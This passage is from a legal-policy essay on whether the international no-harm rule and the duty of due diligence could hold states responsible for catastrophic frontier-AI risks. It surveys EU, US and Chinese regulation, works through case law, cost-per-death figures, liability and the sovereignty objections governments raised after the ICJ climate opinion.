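A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Signatories must consider the risks of biological and other weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and must usually bring in outside evaluators. A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, still has to show that it complies with the Act.

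On paper, the EU AI Act is binding law with penalties, compulsory assessment and some independent testing. Its main weakness is that the duties depend on a developer putting a model on the European market, so a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use might escape them. The Act also deals with systemic risks "at Union level", so a danger to Peru alone would not count, though safeguards against an engineered virus would protect Peruvians too.

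Few frontier developers are based in the EU, so Peru is unlikely to need a claim against a European state. Peru could still use the Act as evidence against the United States. American companies that sell in Europe already have to carry out these assessments, so the US government would struggle to argue that the assessments are impractical.

### The United States

Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release, according to a law firm's briefing, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies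 instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The accord is one page long. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as biological and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor each check that these controls work, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

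The companies have had little time to carry out their commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company could therefore have trained a dangerous model in early December 2026, before those standards existed.

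A court could give the accord some weight as a non-binding standard. But the accord falls short of the vigilant enforcement that *Pulp Mills* requires, because the government cannot punish a company for breaking its promise. The accord could even hurt the United States in court. By signing it, the president asked companies to guard against biological threats and unintended hacking, so his government can no longer claim ignorance of those dangers.

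State laws are a better defence. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the law can apply to a model before its release.

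California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, whether or not the victims are Californians. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits, that California passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with similar elements.

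International law treats the acts of a state such as California as acts of the United States, so the federal government could cite these laws as evidence of due diligence. That defence is harder to make because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which include the country's best safety rules.

### China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The authorities can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. On paper, these measures are stricter than any federal rule in the United States.

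However, the assessment mostly tests for the wrong dangers. The technical standard behind it lists 31 risks, mainly concerning a model's output, including political content, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions to cover these risks. A model could answer them all acceptably and still help someone make a virus.

The 2023 measures also exempt research and any service that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could train a dangerous model and offer it only to foreigners without going through this assessment. That exemption is hard to reconcile with a duty to protect other states.

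In September 2025 China published a revised, non-binding safety framework that discusses loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Like the White House accord, it would help a claimant show that the government knew of the danger, but it would not show that the government had done much about it.

### Notice to other states

None of the three systems requires a government to warn other countries before a developer trains or releases a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but does not require them to. California's reports go to the state, and auditors under the White House accord report to the companies' boards.

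The customary duty to notify begins only after an assessment has confirmed a risk, so a government can avoid the duty by leaving the assessment to the company and never asking for the results. Peru's best complaint at this stage would therefore be that the United States did not require an assessment and examine it. Peru would not have to prove that the model is dangerous, and the remedy would be modest, since a government can order an assessment without permanently stopping the training run.

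If the results confirmed a serious risk, the United States could withhold details that would help a terrorist or a competitor. It could still tell Peru that the model might make a biological weapon easier to produce, what safeguards the developer had added, and when the developer planned to release the model. Peru's health ministry could then at least improve its disease surveillance before the release.

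## How much care is enough without an agreed number

Suppose the United States orders an assessment of the risky model, finds a small chance of catastrophe, requires some safeguards and warns Peru. The company wants to start training. Peru thinks the remaining risk is far too high, but the US government thinks it is acceptable. If they had agreed on a fixed risk level, they could compare the estimated risk with it. Under the no-harm rule, a court would have to decide whether the safeguards amount to due diligence.

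### What courts have measured care against

The main cases differ in where the judges found a standard and whether it contained a number.

| Case | Who set the standard | Did it contain a number? | Who judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trail Smelter, 1941 | The tribunal, partly from US law | Yes, tons of sulphur per hour | A tribunal both countries had accepted | Canada responsible, smelter restricted |
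| Corfu Channel, 1949 | The court, from general principles | No | ICJ | Albania should have warned the ships |
| Genocide judgment, 2007 | The Genocide Convention | No | ICJ | Serbia broke its duty to prevent genocide |
| Pulp Mills, 2010 (informing and notifying) | The river treaty | Yes, deadlines in days | ICJ | Breach |
| Pulp Mills, 2010 (pollution) | The river treaty, the river commission and Uruguay | Yes, milligrams per litre | ICJ | No breach |
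| Seabed opinion, 2011 | The law of the sea convention and mining regulations | No | Seabed Disputes Chamber | Advisory, no state on trial |
| Costa Rica's road, 2015 (assessment) | Customary law | No | ICJ | Breach |
| Costa Rica's road, 2015 (damage) | Customary law | No | ICJ | No significant harm proved |
| Urgenda, 2019 | A range from the IPCC that governments had repeatedly cited | Yes, a 25 per cent cut | Dutch Supreme Court | The government had to cut more |
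| Climate opinion, 2025 | The climate treaties and customary law | A shared 1.5°C goal, no national figure | ICJ | Advisory, no state on trial |

In these environmental cases, no international court found from customary law alone that a state had taken too few precautions. The only breach the courts found under customary law alone was Costa Rica's failure to carry out an assessment.

*Pulp Mills* shows how much judges rely on a benchmark when they have one. Argentina argued that the river near Fray Bentos flowed too slowly to disperse the mill's waste, and the two sides had modelled the flow differently. The International Court of Justice (2010) saw no need to examine the models in detail. It reasoned that the river commission must have allowed for the river's sensitivity when it set its water-quality standards, so Uruguay was not in breach unless someone proved that the mill had exceeded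 them. If the standards proved inadequate, the two countries should revise them. Without those standards, the judges would have had to decide for themselves how much pollution that stretch of river could tolerate.

Exceeding a numerical limit did not decide the case on its own. The commission allowed 0.001 milligrams per litre of phenolic substances, a group of industrial pollutants, and some readings after the mill opened were as high as 0.012. But the river had often exceeded the limit before the mill opened, and the court found too little evidence to attribute any increase to the mill.

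*Corfu Channel* comes closest to an exception, because no treaty or regulation specified how much Albania had to do. But the court did not need to decide how much was enough, since it found that the Albanian authorities had attempted nothing to prevent the disaster.

The Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide without listing the steps they must take. In the genocide judgment, the court found that Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, knew of a serious risk and did nothing. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal reached a similar conclusion about China under the law of the sea convention, finding that it had knowingly tolerated Chinese crews digging up giant clams in the South China Sea, which wrecked the coral. China took no part in that case and rejects the award.

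These precedents are weak against a government that has made some effort. The United States, for example, has a voluntary accord and several state laws. A court could not treat it as having done nothing, so it would have to decide how much more care was due.

### No stopping point on the sliding scale

The sliding scale ranks risks, but it does not show a government that has added ten safeguards whether it has to add an eleventh.

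Legal scholars have criticized the vagueness of due diligence for years. Plakokefalos (2013) wrote that its content "remains elusive" for cross-border environmental harm, even after *Pulp Mills* and the seabed opinion. McIntyre (2020), in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, still found that the conduct expected of states can be uncertain in practice.

The vagueness is partly deliberate. Pemmaraju recalls that when the International Law Commission was drafting its articles on prevention, James Crawford and Bruno Simma wanted to make the duty as specific and uniform as possible. Russia, Switzerland and several other governments, with whom Pemmaraju tended to agree, thought that due diligence was an abstract concept and that lawyers could define it only for a particular activity in a particular setting.

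A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, later listed factors for judging whether a state has taken enough care in a particular case, including how effectively the state controls the area, how predictable the harm is and how important the threatened interest is. According to Pemmaraju, reasonableness is the theme that recurs across different fields of law. A judge could consider all these factors and still not know whether a reasonable government would make AI developers spend $1 billion or $10 billion on safety.

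### A worked example

Some invented figures show what a court would have to decide. Suppose frontier AI development in one country creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. A programme of stricter testing and security would cost $2 billion a year and halve that chance. It would prevent an average of 500 deaths a year, at a cost of $4 million per death averted.

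Governments already weigh cost against lives saved when they decide whether to build a crash barrier. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $13.2 million in 2023. By that standard, the AI programme's safety benefits are worth much more than its cost.

Now suppose that 95 per cent of the victims would be foreigners, and that the government counts only deaths among its own people. The programme costs just as much but averts only 25 deaths that the government counts. Or suppose the government counts everyone but believes the chance of catastrophe is one in a million.

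| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Whose deaths count | Average deaths averted per year | Cost per death averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | Everyone's | 500 | $4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Only the state's own people's | 25 | $80 million |
| 1 in a million | Everyone's | 5 | $400 million |
| 1 in a million | Only the state's own people's | 0.25 | $8 billion |

The no-harm rule settles the disagreement over whether to count foreigners' lives. A government that rejected the programme because it would save only 25 of its own people a year would be ignoring the people abroad whom the rule protects.

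The rule is less clear about whether a foreigner counts for as much as a citizen. The Swiss court in the shooting-range case required the same care at the border as inland, which implies that they count equally. But states consulting under the 2001 articles also weigh the benefits to the state of origin. The exact weight hardly matters in this example, because even if the government counted each foreigner as half a citizen, the programme would cost about $7.6 million per death averted, well under $13.2 million.

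The no-harm rule does not establish how likely harm is. Two governments that both give full weight to harm to foreigners would still disagree about the programme if one put the chance of harm at one in 10,000 and the other at one in a million. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes the problem as Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. The precautionary approach, if it applies to AI, stops a government from treating an unknown chance as zero, but it does not provide a probability to use instead.

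A court might not need an exact probability. If each death is valued at $13.2 million, the programme is worth its cost when the yearly chance of catastrophe is above roughly one in 33,000, so the judges would only have to decide whether the chance was higher or lower than that. This helps if all the credible estimates are on the same side of that threshold, but for frontier AI they fall on both sides.

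The no-harm rule also doesn't say how much a government should spend to prevent a death. British transport planners value preventing one at roughly £2 million, or less than $3 million. A government using that figure would reject a programme that costs $4 million per death prevented, while one using the higher American figure would adopt it. The two governments could agree on all the science, and it would be hard to call either of them careless.

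It is also unclear which country's price on a life should apply when the victims live abroad. The 2001 articles make the affected state's own standards a factor in the balance, so the US government could make the ugly argument that it owes Peruvians less protection because Peru spends less on safety. The climate opinion supports the opposite view, because it holds richer states to a higher standard, but it does not put a price on a life.

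### All available means or reasonable means

Courts have described the duty in two ways that have very different consequences for AI. Paragraph 101 of *Pulp Mills* requires a state to use "all the means at its disposal". The climate opinion, as quoted in Foster's paper for the University of Auckland, is softer and requires states to employ "all means reasonably available to them".

Because a government can always forbid an activity, paragraph 101, read literally, would require the United States to stop every training run that carried a risk of significant harm to foreigners, unless other measures removed the risk completely. In the worked example, the United States would have to adopt the safety programme even at a cost of $400 million per death averted, and would then have to stop development anyway because half the risk would remain.

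The International Court of Justice did not take its own words to require every available means of preventing harm. Argentina complained that Botnia's mill in Uruguay lacked a third stage of wastewater treatment, which would have removed more phosphorus and other nutrients. Uruguay accepted that this was feasible, but said it would use much more energy and more chemicals, and produce more sludge and carbon emissions. The court compared the mill with a European Commission document on the best available techniques for making pulp. It saw no evidence that the mill fell short of them, and found that Uruguay had not breached its duty of due diligence even though the mill lacked the third stage.

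The older American cases are similar. According to the *Trail Smelter Arbitration*, when the US Supreme Court finally restricted one of the Tennessee smelters that Georgia had sued, it ordered only what was "adequate to diminish materially the present probability of damage". Pemmaraju also reports that one aim of the commission's 1996 draft was to facilitate, rather than prohibit, activities that mostly benefit society despite their adverse effects.

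The reasonable reading is much better supported, but it could still require a government to stop AI development. Suppose a complete halt would remove the whole risk but cost $500 billion a year in lost benefits. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, the halt costs $500 million per death averted, and few people would call it reasonable. If the chance is one in 100, the halt averts an average of 100,000 deaths a year at $5 million each. A government that spends up to $13.2 million to prevent a death on the roads would find it hard to justify refusing a halt at that cost.

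Some researchers believe the danger is that large, so on their estimates the reasonable reading leads to much the same result as the literal one. A government that thinks those estimates are far too high would continue, and a court would again have to choose between the estimates. A short delay is easier to defend than a halt. If testers need two more months to find out whether a model can help someone make a virus, waiting for them costs a tiny fraction of $500 billion.

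National law offers a way to tilt such comparisons towards safety. In 1949, an English court considered which precautions were "reasonably practicable" for a mine owner after a miner died in an underground collapse. It held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under that test, a government could not refuse a safety measure merely because it cost $15 million per death averted instead of $13 million. An international court could adopt the test, but it would still need an estimate of the probability of harm.

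A court could also compare a developer with the rest of its industry, as the ICJ did with the mill. If three leading companies restrict what their models reveal about dangerous viruses and a fourth does not, the fourth company's government should have to explain why it allows this. This method identifies a company that lags behind the others, but it gives no protection if even the best company's safeguards are inadequate, which is quite possible with a new technology.

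### Failures that need no number

The best reply to these difficulties is that some failures are obvious whatever level of risk is acceptable. A court does not need to know the probability of harm to see that a government has no law on dangerous AI, never required an assessment or failed to notify an affected state.

The judges in *Pulp Mills* agreed much more readily about missed procedural steps than about pollution. They held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify, but three of them dissented on the pollution. Mayer's indicators for climate policy also cover missed steps, which avoids Judge Nolte's worry about courts choosing percentages.

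In a 1925 arbitration over British property in Spanish Morocco, the arbitrator Max Huber described a minimal degree of vigilance as a natural attribute of any government. Pemmaraju draws on this to argue that every state must, at a minimum, always have a legal system and enough resources to meet its international obligations, including suitable ways to monitor hazardous activities.

The reply is strong because the basic steps are cheap. Suppose an assessment of a frontier model, together with the repairs it prompts, costs $20 million a year and reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people by a fifth. Even if the chance of that catastrophe is one in a million a year, the assessment and repairs avert an average of two deaths a year, at $10 million per death averted. People who think the danger is remote and people who think it is serious should both be willing to pay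 for that, though they would disagree about the $2 billion programme.

But avoiding these failures is only a minimum. Pemmaraju notes that any assessment based on uncertain scientific evidence is bound to be subjective. The US government could require a competent assessment, accept its conclusion that the chance is one in a million, notify Peru and let the company proceed. Peru's experts might put the chance at one in 10,000. The US would have skipped no obvious step, and the two governments would be back to arguing about the number.

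### Harm despite due care

If the United States does everything a court could ask and an AI catastrophe still harms Peru, the United States owes Peru nothing under the no-harm rule, because the duty is only an obligation of conduct.

In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber held that a state which sponsors a mining company is liable only if the state failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. The causal link must be proved. The company is liable for its own wrongful acts, but the state does not have to make up the difference if the company cannot pay. If a company owed $500 million for damage to the seabed and had only $100 million, a state that had supervised it properly would owe none of the remaining $400 million. The chamber suggested a trust fund to cover such gaps.

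The International Law Commission, which spent much longer on the question, first considered a proposal by Julio Barbosa to make states strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Others objected that the activities were lawful. Barbosa then proposed that the state be liable only for failing in its duty of care, while the operator, the company running the activity, would be strictly liable for the harm. A 1996 Commission draft included the principle that the victim should not have to bear the entire loss.

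According to Pemmaraju, most governments, including China's, favoured finishing the work on liability, but a few, including those of Britain, Japan and the Czech Republic, preferred to abandon it.

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) recognise in their preamble that accidents may happen even when a state has complied with its duties of prevention. Victims should then receive prompt and adequate compensation. Liability falls mainly on the operator, without proof of fault, though the law may cap the amount. If the operator's money and insurance run out, an industry fund or a state fund should help cover the rest. States should apply the principles without discriminating by nationality or residence.

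After an AI catastrophe, this would let Peruvians claim compensation from the American developer without showing that anyone had been careless. But the principles are not binding, and the commission did not try to establish how far they reflect customary law. Like the 2001 articles, they cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences.

The International Law Commission observes that state liability is accepted "essentially in the case of outer space activities". Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is strictly liable for damage it does on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, which means the state must pay however careful it was. The same applies when a private company launches the object from the state's territory. But if two satellites collide in orbit, liability depends on fault.

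In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under the convention and general international law, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. The convention did not require Canada to show that Soviet engineers had made a mistake or that the risk of a crash had exceeded some limit.

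People on the ground are treated differently because they did not choose to take part in spaceflight and cannot protect themselves from a falling satellite. Peruvians are in much the same position when an AI model is trained in California. But wreckage is fairly easy to trace to whoever launched it, and it would be far harder to prove that a particular model had helped someone design a virus.

Strict liability would also make governments take their own estimates seriously. At $13.2 million per death, a catastrophe that killed 10 million people would create claims of $132 trillion. A government that believed the chance was one in a million a year would expect to pay $132 million a year on average, so it should be willing to promise to compensate the victims. If the chance were one in 10,000, the average would be $13.2 billion a year, and the $2 billion safety programme would save several times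 its cost.

Nobody could pay $132 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. A developer or government that knows it could pay only a small part of the claims has less reason to worry about the rest. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points to the nuclear industry, where private insurers cover losses up to a ceiling, often with state backing. It also asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good.

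Compensation is more useful after a blackout that costs $5 billion than after the deaths of millions. The ICJ made a similar point about rivers in a case it later quoted in *Pulp Mills*, saying that prevention matters because environmental damage is often irreversible and reparation has inherent limits.

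## Which sovereignty objections a duty of care answers

A duty of care does not tell governments how much risk is tolerable. Supposedly, sovereign states can accept it more easily than a fixed risk level. No international court has applied the duty to AI, so the closest test of this is what governments did after the ICJ applied it to the climate in July 2025.

### How governments received the climate opinion

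Several large emitters had asked the court not to go beyond the climate treaties. At the hearings in December 2024, the United States, under President Biden, called the Paris Agreement the clearest expression of what states had consented to. China asked the judges to uphold the UN climate negotiations as the main channel for addressing climate change. Chatham House reports that India, Brazil and China also stressed that responsibility for fossil fuels is global, wherever companies produce them, because people all over the world consume them.

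The court applied customary law anyway, and Vanuatu led the drafting of a General Assembly resolution to welcome the opinion. The Trump administration urged other countries to press Vanuatu to withdraw it, according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*. The resolution calls on all states to comply with their climate obligations "as identified by the Court". Saudi Arabia wanted to replace those words with a phrase about taking the court's views into account "as appropriate". The debate of 20 May 2026, which UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026) records, ended in these votes:

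| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amend the paragraphs on the Paris Agreement's goals and on energy | 53 | 91 | 20 |
| Delete the plan to discuss the opinion again in a later session | 33 | 100 | 23 |
| Weaken "as identified by the Court" | 34 | 97 | 26 |
| Adopt the resolution | 141 | 8 | 28 |

The eight opponents were Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. According to the United Nations voting record, China and Peru voted in favour and India abstained.

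The support was weaker than the 141 votes suggest, because several governments voted yes but stated legal reservations. Canada said that customary law on climate change was not yet fully developed. Timor-Leste said that its vote was not evidence of *opinio juris*. In *The UK’s explanation of vote on the UN General Assembly resolution*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Archie Young, said that his government still had reservations about applying customary law to the climate at all. He added that Britain had opposed the amendments to keep a negotiated package together, whatever it thought of their substance. A claimant in an AI case could therefore cite the resolution as political support for the court, but not as showing that 141 governments had accepted a broad duty of prevention.

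### Consent

Russia argued that a climate duty could bind all states only if they all expressly consented, because anything else would contradict their sovereign equality. Israel took much the same position when the debate resumed on 4 June (UN Transcripts, *General Assembly*, 2026). The argument looks even stronger for AI, since no court has said that the no-harm rule covers it.

But if express consent were always necessary, there would be no customary law. Customary law protects a serving president or prime minister from prosecution in other countries' courts, and the Russian and Israeli governments have good reason to value that protection.

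The US objection was narrower: its representative said it was "legally wrong" that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the global climate as a whole. She did not dispute that a state must avoid injuring its neighbours, the principle the United States relied on at Trail. A virus designed with an American model that killed people in Peru would injure a particular state, so in this respect it is closer to the smoke at Trail than to global warming. To object in that case, the US government would have to rely on its other argument, that the rule does not cover software.

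That argument might succeed. If AI needs a customary rule of its own, the rule is at most beginning to form, and any government can still become a persistent objector. Belize, speaking for the small island states about maritime boundaries, told the Assembly that the persistent objector doctrine exists for this purpose, but that one state's disagreement does not stop a rule from existing. To use the doctrine, the United States would have to object to the duty itself. Attacks on "global governance" are probably too vague, since a government can oppose a world regulator and still accept that it must take care not to harm others.

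Belize also argued that the practice of specially affected states should carry extra weight. The ICJ has looked for the practice of such states since a 1969 case about the North Sea, but it is unclear which states would qualify for AI. Peru could claim to be specially affected because it bears a risk it cannot control, and the United States and China could claim the same because they would have to do most of the regulating. If a court accepted the claim of the United States and China, those two governments could come close to preventing the rule from forming.

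Frédéric Sourgens, a professor of energy law at Tulane University, also raises the question of the US Senate's consent. The Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, on the ground that the duties it accepted were purely procedural. The ICJ has now read substantive duties into the agreement. Sourgens thinks this arguably means the Senate's approval was necessary, which could make it harder for a future president to rejoin. He also notes that the United States stayed out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of worries about sovereignty, and that the ICJ's opinion does little to ease them.

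A president who wanted to sign a loosely worded AI agreement could face the same difficulty. Opponents in the Senate would say a court might later find binding duties in it, and could cite the climate opinion as proof.

The duty of care answers the consent objection only if the no-harm rule is already general enough to cover AI, because a state would then be too late to object. Otherwise the objection succeeds, and the states most likely to raise it are those whose companies build the models.

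### Domestic choice

The United States told the Assembly that the court's rule would "impermissibly interfere with each State's sovereign rights" to manage its own energy policy. The objection would be stronger for AI, because AI policy affects defence and free speech as well as industry. A judge in The Hague who set that policy would not be accountable to American voters.

A duty of care partly answers sovereignty objections by leaving the choice of methods to each state. Sourgens emphasises that the ICJ did not tell governments which technologies to use or even order them to give up fossil fuels. Down To Earth's *US opposes, India and 27 nations abstain* quotes Jeffrey Qi of the International Institute for Sustainable Development as saying that countries keep their discretion over how to adapt to a warmer climate but must demonstrate due diligence. An American government could likewise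 choose between licensing AI developers, making them liable for harm and sending inspectors into their laboratories.

The freedom has limits. On Sourgens's reading, a government with little money may put shelter and clean water before cutting emissions, but it may not justify an inadequate effort by saying it prefers economic growth. If the same distinction applied to AI, the United States could not refuse safeguards merely because they would slow a profitable industry. It would probably plead national security instead, which a court would find much harder to dismiss.

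The better answer is that the affected state is sovereign too. In 1928, deciding a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over the island of Palmas, Max Huber wrote that a state's exclusive right to act in its own territory brings a duty to protect the rights of other states there. The UN's Stockholm Declaration of 1972 recognizes both a sovereign right of states to exploit their own resources under their own policies and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. The American complaint about energy policy relies on the sovereign right.

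Michael Kratsios's argument that the American people's representatives should legislate for the American people has the same weakness. Peruvians have as much right as Americans to decide through their own institutions how much danger to accept, and a training run in California that puts people in Lima at risk takes part of that decision away from them. China made the related point in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products and services abroad.

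Peru cannot have a veto either, because then it would be making American policy. An arbitral tribunal rejected such a veto in 1957. France wanted to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees to generate electricity and return the same amount to the river before it reached Spain. Spain said France needed its agreement. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain and give reasonable consideration to its interests, but could then go ahead. Due diligence is a similar compromise, since the state of origin decides but may not ignore the people across the border.

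This is the objection that a duty of care answers best. The objection still holds for dangers confined to one country. The no-harm rule would not apply, for example, to a model that could only corrupt American tax records. But few of the catastrophes people fear from frontier AI would stay within one country, so the rule would apply to much of a country's AI policy. And if delaying a model were the only measure that worked, the freedom to choose between methods would matter little.

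### Difference

Developing countries raised the difference objection most often in the climate debate. Ethiopia, which abstained, said the opinion should not impose new burdens on countries that had contributed almost nothing to the problem. Malaysia voted in favour but said the stringent standard of care must not become a uniform one that ignored national circumstances.

A duty of care answers this objection almost completely, because it requires more of states that can do more. Kenya might satisfy it by checking the safety records of the models its ministries buy, while the United States would have to know what its developers are training.

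A duty of care is politically difficult because it demands the most from the two countries that lead in AI. The United States could hardly reject the principle outright, because it relied on it in May 2026, when its representative complained that the resolution left out the court's caveat that a country's responsibilities grow as its economy develops. She said that such countries "should not be given a free pass", presumably with China in mind. By the same reasoning, the country with the strongest AI industry owes the most care over AI. China usually describes itself as a developing country, but a court would probably look at its ability to supervise AI developers, which is considerable.

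Lower standards for weaker states also create a gap in protection. A virus designed with an AI model kills as many people whether the model was trained in a country with three AI regulators or three hundred. A fixed risk level would at least hold both countries to the same standard, so the flexibility that answers the objection leaves affected states somewhat less safe.

### The outside judge

India abstained partly because the resolution did not mention climate finance. Speaking for India, Gahlot (2026) also objected in *Adoption of the Resolution on the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* that the resolution imposed "external benchmarks for ambition" and might invite judicial scrutiny of national climate plans.

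This is a serious objection to a duty of care, because due diligence is an objective standard and someone other than the state has to apply it. That judgment also comes after the state has acted. Suppose the US government requires three months of testing before a model's release in 2027, a disaster follows in 2028, and a court decides in 2033 that a careful government would have required six. The officials who chose three months could not have looked up the required length beforehand. With a fixed risk level, they could at least have compared a risk estimate with the limit before the release, although someone would still have had to check the estimate.

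In practice, states avoid an outside judge by not consenting to one, as the lack of a court to hear an Australian claim shows. They were equally careful about the follow-up to the climate opinion. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report, during the session that opens in September 2027, on ways to advance compliance, according to the UN's *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. Vanuatu assured governments that the resolution did not assign responsibility to any state, and the European Union said the report should not do so either. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) called the resolution flawed because its follow-up mechanism cannot assess whether anyone has complied.

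Sourgens concludes that the opinion provides "little by way of actionable threat" if a state falls short. He also doubts that a claim for breach of the duty to prevent harm could succeed without proof that the failure caused harm, which is the opposite of Brunnée's reading.

So a government has little reason to fear an outside judge at present, and for the same reason the duty does little for an affected state. Any reform that let Peru take its claim to court would also give the United States a real ground for objecting.

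National courts partly avoid the objection to foreign judges. In a case about Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, a Dutch court cited the ICJ's opinion as evidence of an international consensus and ordered the government to act on climate adaptation there (Tabak 2026, *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case*). The government has appealed. American judges are unlikely to do the same for AI. They accept that customary international law is part of US law, but they generally let an act of Congress or a controlling decision by the president override it.

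### Official positions on AI limits

Governments have mostly aimed their statements about AI at treaties, regulators and global governance, and their reasons may or may not also count against a duty of care.

The United States has raised several objections. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and his government declined to sign the summit's declaration. In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. He has also criticised the focus on speculative risks.

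The argument about central control does not apply to a duty of care, because each state would carry it out through its own laws and officials. The argument about regulation applies fully, because safeguards cost a developer the same whether a treaty or a customary duty requires them. A company might prefer a fixed limit, because it would know when it had done enough. The argument about speculative risks also applies, perhaps more strongly, since plausible indications of danger can trigger the duty.

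The US government supports international checks on some dangers. In September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI system to verify that countries were complying with the ban on biological weapons. Although he had foreign weapons programmes in mind rather than American software companies, it is awkward to support international verification against engineered diseases but object to another country's questions about what an American model can do with a virus as an intrusion.

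China, by contrast, objects mainly to rules that a few rich countries write for everyone else. Its action plan on AI governance, published in July 2025, lists respect for sovereignty among its principles, supports a central role for the UN and calls for risk assessment. Its government has also proposed a world organisation for co-operation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai. Customary law answers China's main objection in principle, because it also binds its strongest supporters. But China has never accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and it rejected the award in the South China Sea case, so it would probably still object to an outside judge.

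Japan's wish for states to take different approaches to monitoring models is compatible with a duty of care, which lets them do that.

Prime Minister Burnham wants an international accord on limits to acceptable AI risk, so his government is open to the kind of fixed limit that others see as a threat to sovereignty. Yet Britain told the ICJ and then the General Assembly that it doubted whether customary law applied to the climate. It did welcome the court's finding that a stringent standard of care applies when states prepare their plans under the Paris Agreement, a treaty Britain has joined. A government that thinks this way can more easily accept a strict limit it has negotiated than a vague duty that judges have extended. India similarly holds that its climate obligations arise only from outcomes agreed in the UN climate process.

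A state that worries about its freedom to choose methods will therefore find a duty of care easier to accept than a fixed risk level, while one that worries mostly about consent will find it harder.

### Whether the objections are only postponed

Critics can say that a duty of care only postpones the argument about numbers until somebody tries to apply the duty. The climate record mostly supports them. Governments raised all four objections in the General Assembly ten months after a unanimous opinion.

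The court's opinion had done little for climate diplomacy by April 2026. At the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, Saudi Arabia called any discussion of it a "red line", and the conference president's concluding decision did not mention it. Tabak, writing in April 2026 for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, judged that global climate action had gone backwards since the court issued the opinion. She found that it had some influence in the courts and in a declaration on moving away from fossil fuels, which cited it favourably.

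Sovereignty was not the only reason. Tabak reports that governments' legal teams had worked too little with the people who negotiated in Brazil, and that funding cuts had weakened the groups that might have helped. Trump had ordered the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement six months before the opinion, so the opinion did not cause it. But the opinion also failed to bring the country back or to stop it from leaving the main UN climate convention as well.

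But an agreed number would not have ended the argument either, since governments already had one for the climate. Russia told the Assembly that 1.5°C was an ambitious political goal and "in no way" a legally binding threshold, more than ten years after governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement. A government that disliked the result of applying an AI limit of one in 50,000 per year could likewise say that the figure was only an aspiration, or that its own experts put the risk below it.

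The objectors also lost the votes. When Saudi Arabia tried to make the court's findings optional, only 34 states supported it. Before the opinion, a government could simply say that its climate policy was its own business. Now it has to argue either that the court was wrong, which most other governments have rejected, or that its own efforts are good enough. That is a real change, though it has not yet measurably cut any country's emissions.

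### The case for delay

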